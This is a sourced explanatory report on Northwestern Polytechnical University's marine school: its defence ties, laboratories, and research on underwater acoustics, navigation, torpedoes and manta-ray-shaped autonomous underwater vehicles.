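# Northwestern Polytechnical University's underwater vehicle and marine autonomy research

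## The School of Marine Science and Technology and its laboratories

Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU) is a public science and engineering university in Xi'an, an inland city in north-western China. It has about 28,000 students, roughly half of them postgraduates. Its specialities are aeronautics, astronautics and marine technology, which NPU calls its "three *hang*" (三航) because the Chinese words for aviation, spaceflight and seafaring all start with the same character. Most of the marine work takes place in the School of Marine Science and Technology (航海学院, "the School"). Its fields include uncrewed underwater vehicles, torpedoes, underwater sound and navigation.

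NPU answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry, rather than to the Ministry of Education, as most leading Chinese universities do. It is one of seven universities under this arrangement, nicknamed the "Seven Sons of National Defence" (国防七子). They are not military academies, which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, runs itself, but most observers think they work closely with the PLA. NPU is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

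### Why autonomy is hard under water

An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) is an underwater craft with nobody aboard. Some UUVs are remotely operated vehicles, which a pilot on a ship steers through a cable. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) carries out its mission without an operator steering it. An underwater glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and uses wings to turn that motion into forward travel. It is slow, but it needs so little power that it can stay at sea for weeks or months. Other Chinese universities divide the field similarly. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Marine Technology*, for example, treats remotely operated vehicles, AUVs and gliders as separate families.

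The main difficulty for all of them is that seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. A radio signal in the sea drops to about a third of its strength over roughly 250/√f metres, where f is its frequency in hertz. At 10,000 hertz, far below ordinary broadcasting, that distance is 2.5 metres. At the frequencies of satellite navigation it is about a centimetre. A submerged vehicle therefore can't get a satellite fix or be steered from shore by ordinary radio. Cameras work only at close range, up to a few tens of metres in very clear water and perhaps one or two in a muddy harbour.

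Sound travels much further than radio underwater, so vehicles there use it for most of the tasks that radio performs in air. They detect it with hydrophones, which are underwater microphones, often arranged in a row so that small differences in arrival time give the direction of the source. But sound travels at only about 1,500 metres a second. A signal from a beacon three kilometres away takes two seconds to arrive, and a vehicle moving at two metres a second travels four metres in that time. Sound also bends where temperature, salinity or pressure changes, and it echoes off the surface and the sea floor. An acoustic link also carries far less data than a radio link.

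Between acoustic fixes, a vehicle depends on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A computer adds up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get position, so errors add up too. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration gives a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If a sensor reads 0.001 m/s² too high, the position estimate is off by 180 metres after ten minutes.

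Engineers get around this by combining instruments. A Doppler velocity log, for example, bounces sound off the sea floor and calculates the vehicle's speed from the change in the echo's pitch. *Underwater Integrated Navigation* presents one design that combines inertial sensors with such a log, and another that combines them with acoustic positioning and a depth gauge. The second design also corrects for mismatched timing between the acoustic and inertial measurements, an error that the researchers think their field underrates. Building a good AUV therefore takes people who understand sound in the sea, people who can estimate a position from imperfect instruments, and people who can design a hull and a propeller. The School's departments and degrees are divided along roughly the same lines.

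### History, staff and degrees

The School began in May 1956 as the "Third Mechanic Department" of one of the institutes that merged to form Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU) a year later. It became the School of Marine Engineering in April 1989 and changed its name again in July 2003. These dates come from NPU's *Overview* of the School, an undated web page that mentions no year later than 2016.

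Other figures on that page are less reliable. NPU puts the staff at "over 179", including four academicians (members of China's national academies). NPU's *Message from the Dean*, also undated, gives the same total but only three academicians. Pan Guang signed that message as dean, but *Northwestern Polytechnical University and CSSC 716 Research Institute Sign Strategic Cooperation Agreement* (Fan, 2018) names Yang Yixin as dean in November 2017. At least one of the two NPU pages probably gives an outdated number, so 179 is best treated as a rough staff count for the later 2010s. NPU also counts five departments but names only four, which cover mechanical and power engineering, electronics and communications, acoustics and information engineering, and environmental engineering and automatic control.

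Yang has since become a vice-president of NPU and chairs the underwater acoustics branch of the Acoustical Society of China. The branch held its 2025 meeting at NPU in July, with just over 50 specialists attending, according to the society's notice *中国声学学会水声学分会 2025 年工作会议暨学术报告会在西北工业大学成功举办*. A researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke on intelligent uncrewed vehicles for underwater attack and defence, and Xie Lei of NPU spoke on how internal waves in the deep ocean disturb sound and sonar signal processing. Yang's position suggests that NPU has some standing among China's underwater acousticians, though hosting a meeting is weak evidence of research quality.

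The School's degrees are better documented. In 2016 it merged at least eight undergraduate subjects into four: naval architecture and ocean engineering; underwater acoustics; information engineering; and detection, guidance and control technology, the study of how a craft finds a target and steers towards it. NPU's *Supervisor and Major List for 2026 Master Application* (2025), a page for foreign applicants, also lists four subjects, but ocean engineering and technology has replaced detection, guidance and control. The change probably came in 2021, when one of the four won approval. The guidance teaching may have stopped, or it may have moved to information engineering, which now has "including control" in brackets after its name.

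Foreign students can study a fair amount of this. The master's programme in control science includes optimal estimation theory, the mathematics of combining noisy instrument readings, and courses on the navigation and motion control of underwater vehicles. The programme in naval architecture and ocean engineering covers the fluid mechanics of UUVs, computational ocean acoustics, and arrays for underwater sound. NPU also offers a four-year bachelor's degree taught in English, which its *International Program* describes as preparation for industry and academia. Its courses include underwater acoustics, signal processing and underwater vehicle navigation. NPU teaches these subjects openly, so they are presumably the common basis of the field, and whatever the School keeps secret will concern how its researchers apply them.

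### Laboratories and test tanks

Four laboratories matter most for underwater vehicles:

- The Underwater Information and Control Laboratory is a state key laboratory, the senior grade in China's system. It works on underwater sensing, acoustics, navigation and control, and there is evidence that it also bears a torpedo-guidance name.
- The Key Laboratory of Ocean Acoustics and Sensing, which belongs to the ministry's own network, studies how sound behaves in the ocean and runs experiments at sea.
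- The Key Laboratory of Unmanned Underwater Vehicle works, as its name indicates, on the vehicles themselves. NPU mentions it only in passing.
- The state laboratory for "Acoustic Engineering and Detection Technology" deals with acoustic testing. "Detection" here probably means measuring and checking equipment rather than finding submarines.

English names for these bodies vary, so it is easy to count one laboratory twice. NPU's *Overview* lists a laboratory of "Marine Acoustic Information Perception" in one paragraph and of "Ocean Acoustics and Sensing" in another. Both names seem to translate 海洋声学信息感知, since a 2021 article about the laboratory, *海洋声学信息感知实验室海洋声学实验与人才培养*, has that phrase in its Chinese title and "Ocean Acoustics and Sensing" in its English one. The laboratory was then nearly five years old, according to the article, which puts its start at about 2016. The article is mostly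 about management, sea experiments and student training, but it explicitly starts from the needs of national defence in the deep sea.

The School also has a research centre for intelligent acoustics and voice communication, and a "111 Center", part of a national scheme that brings foreign scholars to Chinese universities. The 111 Center studies ocean sensing and draws on all the laboratories above except the one for acoustic testing.

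Xi'an is far from the sea, so much of the early work takes place in test tanks. The largest is a towing tank 170 metres long and 6 by 7 metres in cross-section. In a towing tank, a carriage pulls a hull or scale model through still water while instruments measure drag and other forces on it. At four metres a second, a run lasts at most about forty seconds. In a water tunnel, pumps drive water past a stationary model, so a test can last as long as the engineers want. The School's tunnel runs at high speed, so it is suitable for studying cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles around fast propellers and bodies. Cavitation is noisy and wears away metal, and it matters for both torpedoes and research vehicles.

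The School's anechoic tank measures 20 by 7 by 8 metres. Its walls absorb sound, so engineers can calibrate a hydrophone or measure a propeller's noise without echoes. The tank is too small for low-frequency work. Sound at 100 hertz has a wavelength of 15 metres in water, about twice the tank's width, and no practical lining absorbs it well. Low frequencies carry furthest in the ocean, so research on long-range detection has to take place in a lake or at sea.

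Other laboratories cover propulsion, noise and vibration, and the simulation of navigation and control. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the vehicle's real control computer runs as if at sea, while a second computer sends it simulated sensor readings and calculates how the vehicle would respond. Engineers can then find software faults without risking the vehicle. Gao, Yan and colleagues at NPU worked on this method for AUVs in *Improving hardware-in-the-loop simulation system for AUV navigation and control software development*.

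### Taicang, Ningbo and St Petersburg

NPU has also opened sites nearer the coast. The larger is a campus at Taicang, between Suzhou and Shanghai, planned for ten schools and around 10,000 students. Some marine research goes on there. Bingyong Guo, who edited *Offshore Renewable Energy* with Lian, Fu and others, has an NPU address in Taicang. However, the book is about civilian energy, and one address does not show that vehicle research has moved east. The other site is in Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai, and it is unclear how much it contributes to the School's work.

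The School's partner in Russia is the State Marine Technical University in St Petersburg (SMTU), which trains engineers for naval and merchant shipbuilding. NPU says the two universities founded a joint Institute of Marine Science and Information Technology, but it doesn't say when or describe what the institute has done. The claim appears in the *Overview* and, almost word for word, in the October 2025 list for applicants, so its repetition there is weak evidence that the institute is active.

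Contacts between the two universities continued after the *Overview*. A December 2021 entry on the School's English cooperation page is about choosing students to send to SMTU the following year. An undated item on an unofficial copy of SMTU's English home page describes a marine robotics webinar at which NPU designers presented their Manta AUV. Neither item mentions the joint institute, though the cooperation page has only eleven entries, eight of them from one week in December 2020, so the omission there is weak evidence. On the Russian side, the profile *Turichin Gleb Andreevich* lists SMTU's Chinese partners for joint degree programmes in shipbuilding as Harbin Engineering University and Zhejiang Ocean University. It seems likely that the institute exists mainly on paper and that ordinary academic contact has continued outside it.

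### Two descriptions on one page

The October 2025 list for applicants opens with a paragraph about the School in Chinese and another in English. The Chinese paragraph gives the School's main fields as underwater weapons (水中兵器), underwater acoustics, underwater vehicles and ocean engineering, in that order. The English paragraph gives them as "marine information processing, underwater vehicle, marine engineering" and has no equivalent for "underwater weapons", the usual Chinese term for torpedoes, mines and similar weapons.

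It looks as though a member of NPU's staff put a new Chinese text above an old English one, and colleagues have copied the pair every year since. The English sentence also appears in the *Overview*, which seems to date from about 2016. The Chinese paragraph mentions a degree approved in 2021, so it must be newer. Both texts appear in NPU's *2022 PhD Major Information and Supervisor List* (2021) and in the list for the 2027 intake, *2027年航海学院硕士国际学生专业及导师信息表* (2025). These details fit this explanation better than deliberate concealment, though someone may once have chosen the English wording to hide something from foreigners.

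NPU is also not very careful to avoid military language elsewhere in English. The *Overview* lists two "national defense innovation teams" among the School's honours. Further down the same October 2025 page, the English description of the master's degree in ocean engineering gives "national ocean security" as one of its purposes. The School's English news items include one from December 2024 about a forum on ordnance science, the academic discipline of weapons. In April 2025 the School launched a "Deep Blue" Sword-Forging Class, which NPU's *Mission and Responsibility in Building a Strong Maritime Nation* (2025) announces in a single sentence without saying what the class will study. "Forging swords" is a common Chinese image for making weapons. Still, a foreign student who read only the English paragraph, or only the dean's message about using research to "better understand, protect, and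 utilize the oceans", would not learn that weapons come first in the School's own list of fields.

The School's descriptions of its degrees, departments and tanks are reliable, apart from the outdated numbers, and its statements of purpose can be taken at face value when they are as plain as the Chinese paragraph. None of these descriptions includes a budget or names a customer. NPU reports that the School has won a first prize in the National Scientific and Technological Progress Award, five second prizes and more than 120 provincial and ministerial awards, but it does not identify the winning projects. Secrecy is probably part of the reason, since The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities* puts NPU among the universities with top-secret security credentials. In August 2018 NPU published a page for the Underwater Information and Control Laboratory on its website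 for foreign students, *State Key Laboratory for Underwater Information and Control* (2018), but it contains only the laboratory's name and the contact details of the international college.

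## Published research on underwater sound, navigation and torpedoes

In November 2025 NPU's research database listed 4,121 publications from the School. It labels them by topic and scores each label relative to the most common one, "simulation result". "Autonomous underwater vehicle" scores 82%, "beamforming" (a way of finding the direction of a sound) 66%, and "experimental result" 50%. Drag reduction, pump-jet propulsion, target recognition and reinforcement learning score lower, as do subjects that have little to do with the sea, such as cooling channels. No label on the page refers to a weapon, although the database contains torpedo papers. The scores are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the School's researchers do more of their work on computers than in the water, which is common in engineering.

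### Finding the direction of a sound

Beamforming relies on small differences in arrival time. Suppose two hydrophones are a distance *d* apart, and a distant source lies at an angle θ from the perpendicular to the line between them. The sound travels an extra *d*·sin θ to reach the further hydrophone, so it arrives there later by

τ = *d*·sin θ / *c*

where *c* is the speed of sound. With hydrophones 0.75 metres apart, sound at 1,500 metres a second and a source 30° off the perpendicular, the extra distance is 0.375 metres and the delay is 0.25 milliseconds.

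To find the direction of a source, a computer picks a trial direction, uses this formula to calculate the delay at each hydrophone, shifts each recording by its delay, and adds the recordings together. If the direction is right, the signals line up and reinforce one another, while most of the noise does not. If the noise is independent at each of *N* hydrophones, the ratio of signal power to noise power increases by a factor of *N*. Repeating this for every direction gives a plot of loudness against bearing, with a peak for each source.

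The peaks are about λ/*L* radians wide, where λ is the wavelength and *L* is the length of the array. For a 24-metre array, the width is 3.6° at 1,000 hertz and 36° at 100 hertz. Low frequencies carry furthest, so long-range listening needs very long arrays, and a small UUV either has to tow one or gets poor bearings. A single straight array also can't show whether a sound comes from its left or right.

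Yang Yixin, the NPU vice-president, and ten others from the School survey ways around these limits in their review *Underwater acoustics* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). One method adjusts the weight of each hydrophone to pass sound from the trial direction and suppress all other sound as far as possible. Another, deconvolution, comes from image processing. It treats the plot of bearings as a sharp picture that the array has blurred in a known way, and calculates the original picture. According to the review, deconvolution already gives finer bearings on real sonar arrays.

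Beamforming usually assumes that sound arrives along a single straight path, but in the sea it also bounces off the surface and the bottom. Matched-field processing uses these extra paths. A computer calculates what the array should receive from a source at each possible range and depth, then looks for the best match with the recording. This can give the source's position, whereas beamforming gives only its direction. But the calculation needs details of the water and sea floor that are difficult to measure, and errors in them can spoil the result. Yang and colleagues think that methods that better tolerate such errors have made good progress over four decades. They attribute the slow move into practical use partly to a lack of research into noise that differs from what the detector expects.

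They also acknowledge that bearings from small platforms are imprecise. Specifications for underwater vehicles generally allow an error of 5°, which is almost 900 metres at a range of ten kilometres. Combining bearings from several places reduces the error, but not enough. In one study they cite, five arrays with bearing errors of 2° to 5° covered an area of 30 by 20 kilometres, and the median position error was about a kilometre. With real data from four moored stations and errors of 5° to 8°, the calculated track drifted from the true one as the target moved away.

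NPU researchers have therefore proposed that each station send a plot of direction and frequency rather than a single bearing, which gives the central computer more information. *Cooperative Target State Estimation of Multiple AUVs Based on an Enhanced IMM-UKF* describes a different approach to the same problem, in which several AUVs each estimate a target's motion from bearings and a computer combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

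Recognising a target is a separate task from locating it. Deep learning now gives the best results on two standard collections of ship recordings, ShipsEar and DeepShip. Recordings of underwater targets are hard to obtain, so Yang and colleagues consider training with few examples one of the main difficulties. They also worry that the features a network learns have little connection with the target's physics, which makes it hard to explain the network's mistakes or predict its performance in new conditions.

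The review is explicit about the naval purpose of this research. It opens with a long list of foreign surveillance arrays and submarine sonars, and calls underwater acoustics vital to China's coastal defence. Because submarines are getting quieter, it predicts that detection will move to lower frequencies and to networks of fixed stations and uncrewed vehicles. It also calls for sonar that can analyse a changing battlefield and adjust its own search.

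### A tripwire for underwater vehicles

Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. A small AUV reflects very little sound back to a sonar whose transmitter and receiver are in the same place. Much more of the sound scatters forwards, and sound-absorbing tiles on a hull do not prevent this. A receiver on the far side could therefore detect the vehicle as it crosses the line between the source and the receiver. But the receiver also picks up the direct pulse, which is more than a hundred times as powerful as the scattered sound, a problem Yang and colleagues compare to looking straight into the sun.

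Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental demonstration of forward scattering barrier for AUV intruder*, tried to solve this in a real harbour. They repeatedly transmitted a pulse that swept steadily through a band of frequencies. An adaptive filter, which keeps adjusting itself to fit the incoming signal, estimated the direct pulse and removed it. A vehicle crossing the line between the source and receiver disturbs the sound, so the filter's estimate fits less well. The researchers added up these errors to make a detection index. They sent an AUV across the line several times and could tell when each crossing took place, even with a fairly quiet source. Performance depended on the positions of the source, the AUV and the receiver.

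This is better evidence than most of the School's papers offer, since it involved a real vehicle in real water. But the system, like a tripwire, only showed when something crossed it. It did not give a full track or identify the intruder.

Lei, He and colleagues (2025) partly fixed that in *Habor protection with underwater acoustic barrier*. Working with the Han Jiang National Laboratory, they put several sources and receivers on buoys and sent the results by satellite. In a sea trial the system again showed each crossing clearly, and the team could also estimate the target's range by combining data from different buoys. Yang is an author of both papers. Harbour protection is defensive, and civilian ports might want it too. But the same physics applies to submarines, and Yang and colleagues list forward-scattering sonar among the ways to find acoustically stealthy targets at long range.

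### Dead reckoning and vehicles that correct one another

A submerged vehicle must also track its own position. In dead reckoning, it starts from a known point and repeatedly adds the distance travelled along its current heading. Most AUVs do this with a Doppler log and either inertial sensors or a compass, as Durrant, Meyers and colleagues (2025) note in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, a paper from outside NPU. Recognisable landmarks can limit the accumulated error, but much of the sea floor has few of them.

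Small errors build up with distance. If the heading is wrong by half a degree, the vehicle ends up 87 metres to one side after ten kilometres. If the speed reading is 0.5% too high, the position estimate is also off by 50 metres along the track. Surfacing for a satellite fix corrects both, but it interrupts the mission and makes the vehicle easier to see.

Beacons are the traditional alternative. A 2022 review from NPU's UUV laboratory, *Development trend and key technologies of autonomous underwater vehicles* (Song, Pan and colleagues), sorts acoustic positioning systems by their baseline, the distance between beacons or hydrophones. Long-baseline systems have 100 to 600 metres between them and short-baseline systems 1 to 50 metres. Ultra-short-baseline systems fit their hydrophones into less than a metre and find direction from delays, as in the formula above. The review's tables of vehicles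 cover two American families, Bluefin and Remus. The Remus 6000 can dive to 6,000 metres and run for 22 hours at four knots. The School presumably measured its own vehicles against these in 2022.

More recent work at NPU uses the vehicles themselves as beacons. A vehicle can calculate its distance from a neighbour by timing a sound signal from it, which places the vehicle somewhere on a sphere around that neighbour. A depth gauge reduces the sphere to a circle, and distances to other neighbours can reduce the circle to a point. But the neighbours' own positions are uncertain too, so the navigation method has to set how much the vehicle relies on each one.

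*UUV Cluster Distributed Navigation Fusion Positioning Method with Information Geometry* (2025) describes one way to do this. Each vehicle stores its position as a best estimate together with a covariance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is in each direction. It then forms further estimates from its neighbours' positions and their measured distance and direction. If these estimates are *m*ᵢ and their covariances *P*ᵢ, the combined position is

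*m* = (∑*P*ᵢ⁻¹)⁻¹ ∑*P*ᵢ⁻¹*m*ᵢ

The combined estimate is an average in which more certain estimates count for more. In one dimension, for example, one estimate might put the vehicle at 10 metres with a variance of 4, and another at 15 metres with a variance of 1. The combined estimate is then 14 metres with a variance of 0.8, which is more certain than either. The vehicles repeat the exchange until their position estimates settle. When a vehicle sends information back to a neighbour, it leaves out whatever that neighbour supplied, so that nothing is counted twice. The researchers also convert each vehicle's sensor readings into a common statistical form to reduce errors from readings taken at different moments.

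They tested the method in a simulation with 50 UUVs moving at three metres a second in random directions, and compared it with three general-purpose methods:

| Method | Average position error | Rounds needed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| NPU's method | 0.98 m | 10 |
| Neural network | 1.90 m | 20 |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 3.09 m | about 15 |
| Recursive least squares | 4.99 m | 10 |

The simulated conditions were favourable. The vehicles shared a box of water only 100 by 100 by 50 metres, with a fixed beacon at each corner, and every vehicle could communicate with every other. Sound takes a tenth of a second to travel between opposite corners of the box. If 50 vehicles took turns transmitting and each allowed that long for its signal to arrive, a round would take five seconds, and a vehicle would move 15 metres in that time. The delays would be far longer if the vehicles were spread over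 several kilometres.

The researchers discuss earlier methods that pass estimates between vehicles in much the same way, including one from 2023, but they don't include any of them in the comparison. As a result, the table also can't show how much of the improvement comes from the new statistical treatment.

The team then tried the method with six real UUVs in a lake on NPU's Chang'an campus. The test area measured 120 by 80 metres and had an average depth of ten metres. The method again had the smallest errors of the four methods. When the researchers added false distance readings for 20 seconds, the average error rose by only 0.35 metres. They acknowledge that a lake trial leaves out the difficulties of the deep sea, that low-bandwidth links could lose some of the data, and that clusters of more than 50 vehicles may cause delays.

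The paper mentions only civilian uses, such as seabed minerals, pipeline inspection and tiny medical robots. Yang and colleagues give a more naval reason for working on groups of vehicles. Citing the review by Song and colleagues, they describe NPU research on finding underwater targets in shallow coastal water, in which three "Yongyi" vehicles switched quickly between triangle and line formations and held each accurately. They present this as groundwork for a practical detection capability.

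### Learning to steer and dock

Several recent NPU papers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Training a real AUV this way is risky, because a bad trial may sink it.

Ran, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Docking of Underwater Vehicles*, made training safer by using only data collected beforehand. Sound and light guide their vehicle towards the dock, and a conventional controller handles its motion. The learned program decides only whether to carry on or to back off and try again. Its scoring balances successful docking against efficiency and safety. In lake tests, the team found that the program made docking more reliable in uncertain conditions.

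*Reinforcement learning based self-triggered sliding mode fault-tolerant control for underwater vehicles* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a learned controller for an AUV with damaged rudders. The vehicle has one rudder at the bow and four at the stern in an X shape. A separate program estimates how well each rudder still works, and the controller compensates. To save computing, the controller updates its commands only when the vehicle strays from its course or a fault appears. With two faulty rudders, the method cut sideways error by 55.8% and the energy used for control by 28.1%, compared with a standard formula for sharing steering commands among the rudders. The researchers ran simulations and experiments on real equipment.

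Route planning is at an earlier stage. A common technique grows a tree of random branches from the starting point until one reaches the goal, but many branches are wasted, and some include turns that the vehicle can't make. *Reinforcement learning-based fast-dual-tree RRT path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles* (2025) describes a planner with two trees. A learned program guides a rough tree around obstacles, and a finer tree follows it while staying within the vehicle's limits on movement. In tests on a two-dimensional lake map and a three-dimensional ocean map, with no vehicle in the water, the planner found workable routes faster than similar algorithms.

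In all three cases, the learned part performs a narrow task within an otherwise conventional system. None of these papers describes a vehicle that plans a whole mission itself.

### Anti-submarine warfare and torpedoes

Some of the School's papers are openly about weapons. *Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (2025), by Cao, Shi and colleagues, models an attack by a UUV launched from a submarine. Cao was then a master's student. Shi also lists an address at NPU's Ocean Institute in Taicang, so not all marine work with a Taicang address is civilian.

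The model has five functions: launch, wire guidance, target detection, search and tracking, and attack. After launch, the submarine steers the vehicle and receives information from it through a cable. Once the vehicle is near the target, the submarine orders it to switch on its own sonar. From then on, the vehicle searches, follows and attacks by itself. The researchers call the vehicle a UUV, but in this role it is hard to distinguish from a torpedo. They cite an article on torpedo homing for the detection step.

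Cao and colleagues built a software library, a file of code that other programs can call, for use in a larger simulation of underwater combat. The larger system supplies the submarine, the target and the orders, and the library returns the vehicle's movements and the outcome. Cao and colleagues say that such simulations help to assess weapons and get them to the armed forces sooner. They demonstrate the library with a single simulated engagement, which ends in a hit. They don't compare the model with trial data, so readers can infer little about how a real weapon would perform. The paper is good evidence that students at the School work on anti-submarine weapons and can publish on the subject.

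In *An effective design and simulation of control system...*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2012) simulated the flight of an anti-submarine weapon that glides through the air before it enters the water, and tentatively concluded that the idea could work. Lu, Song and Cui's *Study on the guided trajectory of anti-torpedo torpedo* concerns a torpedo meant to intercept other torpedoes. Song Baowei co-wrote both papers and led the 2022 review of AUVs. At least some of the School's vehicle and torpedo research has therefore involved the same people, which is unsurprising, since both need quiet propulsion, low drag and accurate control.

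It is much harder to tell from the literature whether any of these weapons exists. Wang and colleagues described a conceptual design for the gliding torpedo, and engineers publish many concepts that nobody builds. A lack of later papers wouldn't show whether it was built, because the navy may have lost interest, or it may have adopted the design and stopped its engineers from publishing.

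## Vehicles tested in the water

State media have filmed some of NPU's designs in the water, so these, unlike the gliding torpedo, are known to exist. The best known are the School's vehicles shaped like manta rays, which it has tested in the South China Sea. In August 2026, NPU and a company in Xi'an set a world record by running 116 small AUVs at once in a swimming pool.

### Gliding and flapping

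The manta ray vehicles can either glide or flap. Gliding works as it does in any underwater glider:

1. The vehicle reduces its volume slightly, typically by letting oil flow from an outer bladder into the hull. Its weight stays the same, so it becomes denser than the water and sinks.
2. The nose tilts down, and the water flowing past the wings pushes the vehicle forwards as it falls.
3. At the bottom of the dive, a pump forces the oil back out. The vehicle is now less dense than the water, so it rises with its nose up, and the wings again push it forwards.

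The vehicle uses very little power because its pump works hard only at the bottom of each dive. Forcing out one litre of oil at 1,000 metres takes about 10,000 joules, ignoring pump losses. A 10-watt lamp uses that much in 17 minutes. If the vehicle glides at 30° to the horizontal, one dive and climb carries it about 3.5 kilometres.

Gliders usually travel at only about one knot (half a metre a second), and currents easily push them off course, as Yan, Zhang and Xu (2026) of Harbin Engineering University note in their review *大型无人潜航器多学科总体优化与发展综述*.

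In flapping mode, a wave runs along the two large fins and pushes water backwards. If one fin pushes water backwards and the other pushes it forwards, the vehicle turns on the spot. Changing the stroke can also raise or lower the nose, or hold the vehicle still. Flapping uses more energy than gliding because the fin motors have to keep running, so it suits close work at the destination. According to China Daily's *Manta ray submersible capable of reaching 2,000-meter depths* (2026), NPU's latest vehicle can switch smoothly between the two modes.

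The design should be quiet because its fins beat slowly and can stay still during a glide. Propeller blades make noise by moving fast, and cavitation adds more. The fins also stir up less sediment than a propeller, so cameras near the sea floor get clearer pictures. But the pumps and fin motors make some noise, and the developers don't seem to have published a measured noise level.

### The manta ray series

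The 2019 prototype had a wingspan of 80 centimetres and a top speed of 1.85 kilometres an hour, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop devilfish-shaped soft robot* (2019). It ran on a lithium battery, and Cao Yong, one of the developers, steered it from the shore. NPU's *The successful trial of the bionic manta ray sliding and flying soft-body* (2019) reports that China's science ministry supported the project.

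The team planned three larger versions to test gliding and flapping separately. One would have rigid two-metre wings for gliding. Another would have three-metre wings with flexible tips for gliding with some help from flapping. The third would have fully flexible two-metre wings for flapping. Pan Guang, who led the project, also promised a vehicle that could dive to 1,000 metres and work for a month.

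In September 2021 the team tested a 470-kilogram vehicle off the Paracel Islands, which China calls Xisha. It could dive to 1,025 metres, and the researchers had already used it for observations at a large coral reef, according to Xinhua's *China's biomimetic robot dives up to 1,025 meters in test swim* (2021). Radio Free Asia's *Spy Fish?* gives its wingspan as three metres, so it may have been the planned version with flexible tips.

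By June 2024 there were six variants, weighing from 10 to 720 kilograms. *China develops biomimetic submersibles modeled on manta rays* (Global Times, 2024), a summary of a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists cameras, sonar and satellite positioning among the equipment on a current version. Several variants had completed 60-day glides, twice the endurance Pan had promised. Global Times gave no distance, but at one knot a vehicle would cover almost 2,700 kilometres in 60 days.

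Some details in the Global Times article are doubtful. It dates a 1,025-metre test by a 460-kilogram prototype to 2023, but Xinhua had reported the same depth in 2021 for a 470-kilogram vehicle. It's more likely that a journalist got the year wrong than that the team reached exactly the same depth twice. Global Times also says the series began in 2006, whereas Radio Free Asia says the project began in 2016.

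The version that China Daily reported in June 2026 can withstand 200 atmospheres of pressure, equivalent to a depth of about 2,000 metres. China Daily did not report a dive to that depth, so the figure is best treated as a design limit. The vehicle can also lie dormant on the sea floor until its operators need it, and has software for telling reefs and wrecks from other objects.

China Daily calls the vehicle "remotely operated", but it can hardly be permanently cabled to a ship, since the same article mentions surveys over thousands of kilometres. Operators may send it instructions when it surfaces, or steer it only during close work. Either way, the article is poor evidence of autonomy. Cao Yong said the team still planned to add artificial intelligence and swarm algorithms for navigating with little communication. In 2024 the developers hoped to have swarms as early as 2025, so the swarm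 work has probably fallen behind schedule.

### Reef monitoring and armed reconnaissance

Cao Yong told China Daily that the vehicle could watch coral reefs and hydrothermal vents for long periods without disturbing them. On fish farms, he said, it could give early warning of disease, help with feeding and look for escapes. He also suggested using it for underwater archaeology and teaching. These uses are plausible, and the work at the Paracels suggests that it has at least observed reefs.

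Two years earlier he had also described a military aim. Global Times quoted him as saying that the team would build vehicles of around a tonne, which would carry more, travel further and "eventually reach armed reconnaissance capabilities". The article's opening sentence goes further, describing larger variants for armed reconnaissance as already under development, but Cao Yong's own words only support an ambition. Because he is a senior member of the team, the military purpose is still more than speculation by foreign analysts.

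Reconnaissance would require much less new engineering than weapons, because a quiet vehicle that can wait on the sea floor with a camera and sonar already has most of the necessary capabilities. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told Radio Free Asia that the 2021 vehicle could gather intelligence, but he couldn't imagine it armed "as it stands". The Russian defence analyst Vasily Kashin thought such vehicles could observe the environment and hunt submarines.

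A larger version would also be difficult to build. Yan and colleagues point out that most vehicles that swim like animals are small, and that scaling them up causes problems with materials, structure and energy. They also list limited carrying capacity as a weakness of this kind of propulsion, which matters for a vehicle meant to carry weapons.

### Westlake's earlier dive

Pan told China Daily that the research "fills China's technological gap" in animal-like submersibles that combine wide-area detection with precise work. But Westlake University in Hangzhou had already taken a manta-like vehicle, Sea Guru-I, to the floor of the South China Sea at 2,036 metres in April 2023. On its next dive, to 2,022 metres, it swam along the bottom by flapping its fins, according to Westlake's *World's First Biomimetic Submersible to Dive to 2,000 Meters* (2023).

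Pan's claim can still be true, but only if it is about combining gliding with flapping. Sea Guru-I moves forward using only its fins, so it presumably can't match a glider's range. On depth, Westlake was three years earlier and reported actual dives.

### 116 vehicles in a swimming pool

On 29 August 2026, 116 AUVs travelled together for more than 500 metres in an outdoor pool on NPU's Youyi campus in Xi'an, watched by a Guinness World Records adjudicator and two professors from other universities in the city. *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录* (马, 2026) gives a starting time of 17:56:02 and a finishing time of 18:30:22, so the average speed over 500 metres was about 0.24 metres a second.

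The TH-618 vehicle is 61.5 centimetres long, 20 wide and 28 high. It weighs 5.14 kilograms, so one person can put it in the water. Its control system uses ordinary smartphone hardware, including the camera. Several thrusters let it hover, turn on the spot and move straight up or down, and its software is meant to bring it back into place after a light collision. *西北工业大学116艘水下自主航行器实现同步编队航行 创吉尼斯世界纪录* (冯, 2026) gives a maximum range of 30 kilometres and an endurance of more than eight hours. These figures suggest a cruising speed of about one metre a second, four times the speed in the pool.

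With no radio or satellite signals under water, each vehicle followed a set route without a human operator and used its camera to hold its place in the formation. This helps in large groups, because a vehicle that only tracks its neighbours by camera doesn't need to share a slow acoustic channel with a hundred others. NPU's method for navigating a cluster by sound requires vehicles to exchange signals over such a channel.

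The camera was probably also essential for staying on course. 冯 gives the navigation accuracy as 5% or better. If that means 5% of the distance travelled, the error could reach 25 metres over 500 metres, and 1.5 kilometres over the full 30-kilometre range. Since 25 metres is half the length of an Olympic pool, vehicles relying on dead reckoning alone would soon have hit the walls. They presumably corrected their courses by using the camera to track one another, the walls or the floor. In open water, where there are no walls, the vehicles could track one another and stay in formation while the whole group drifted off course.

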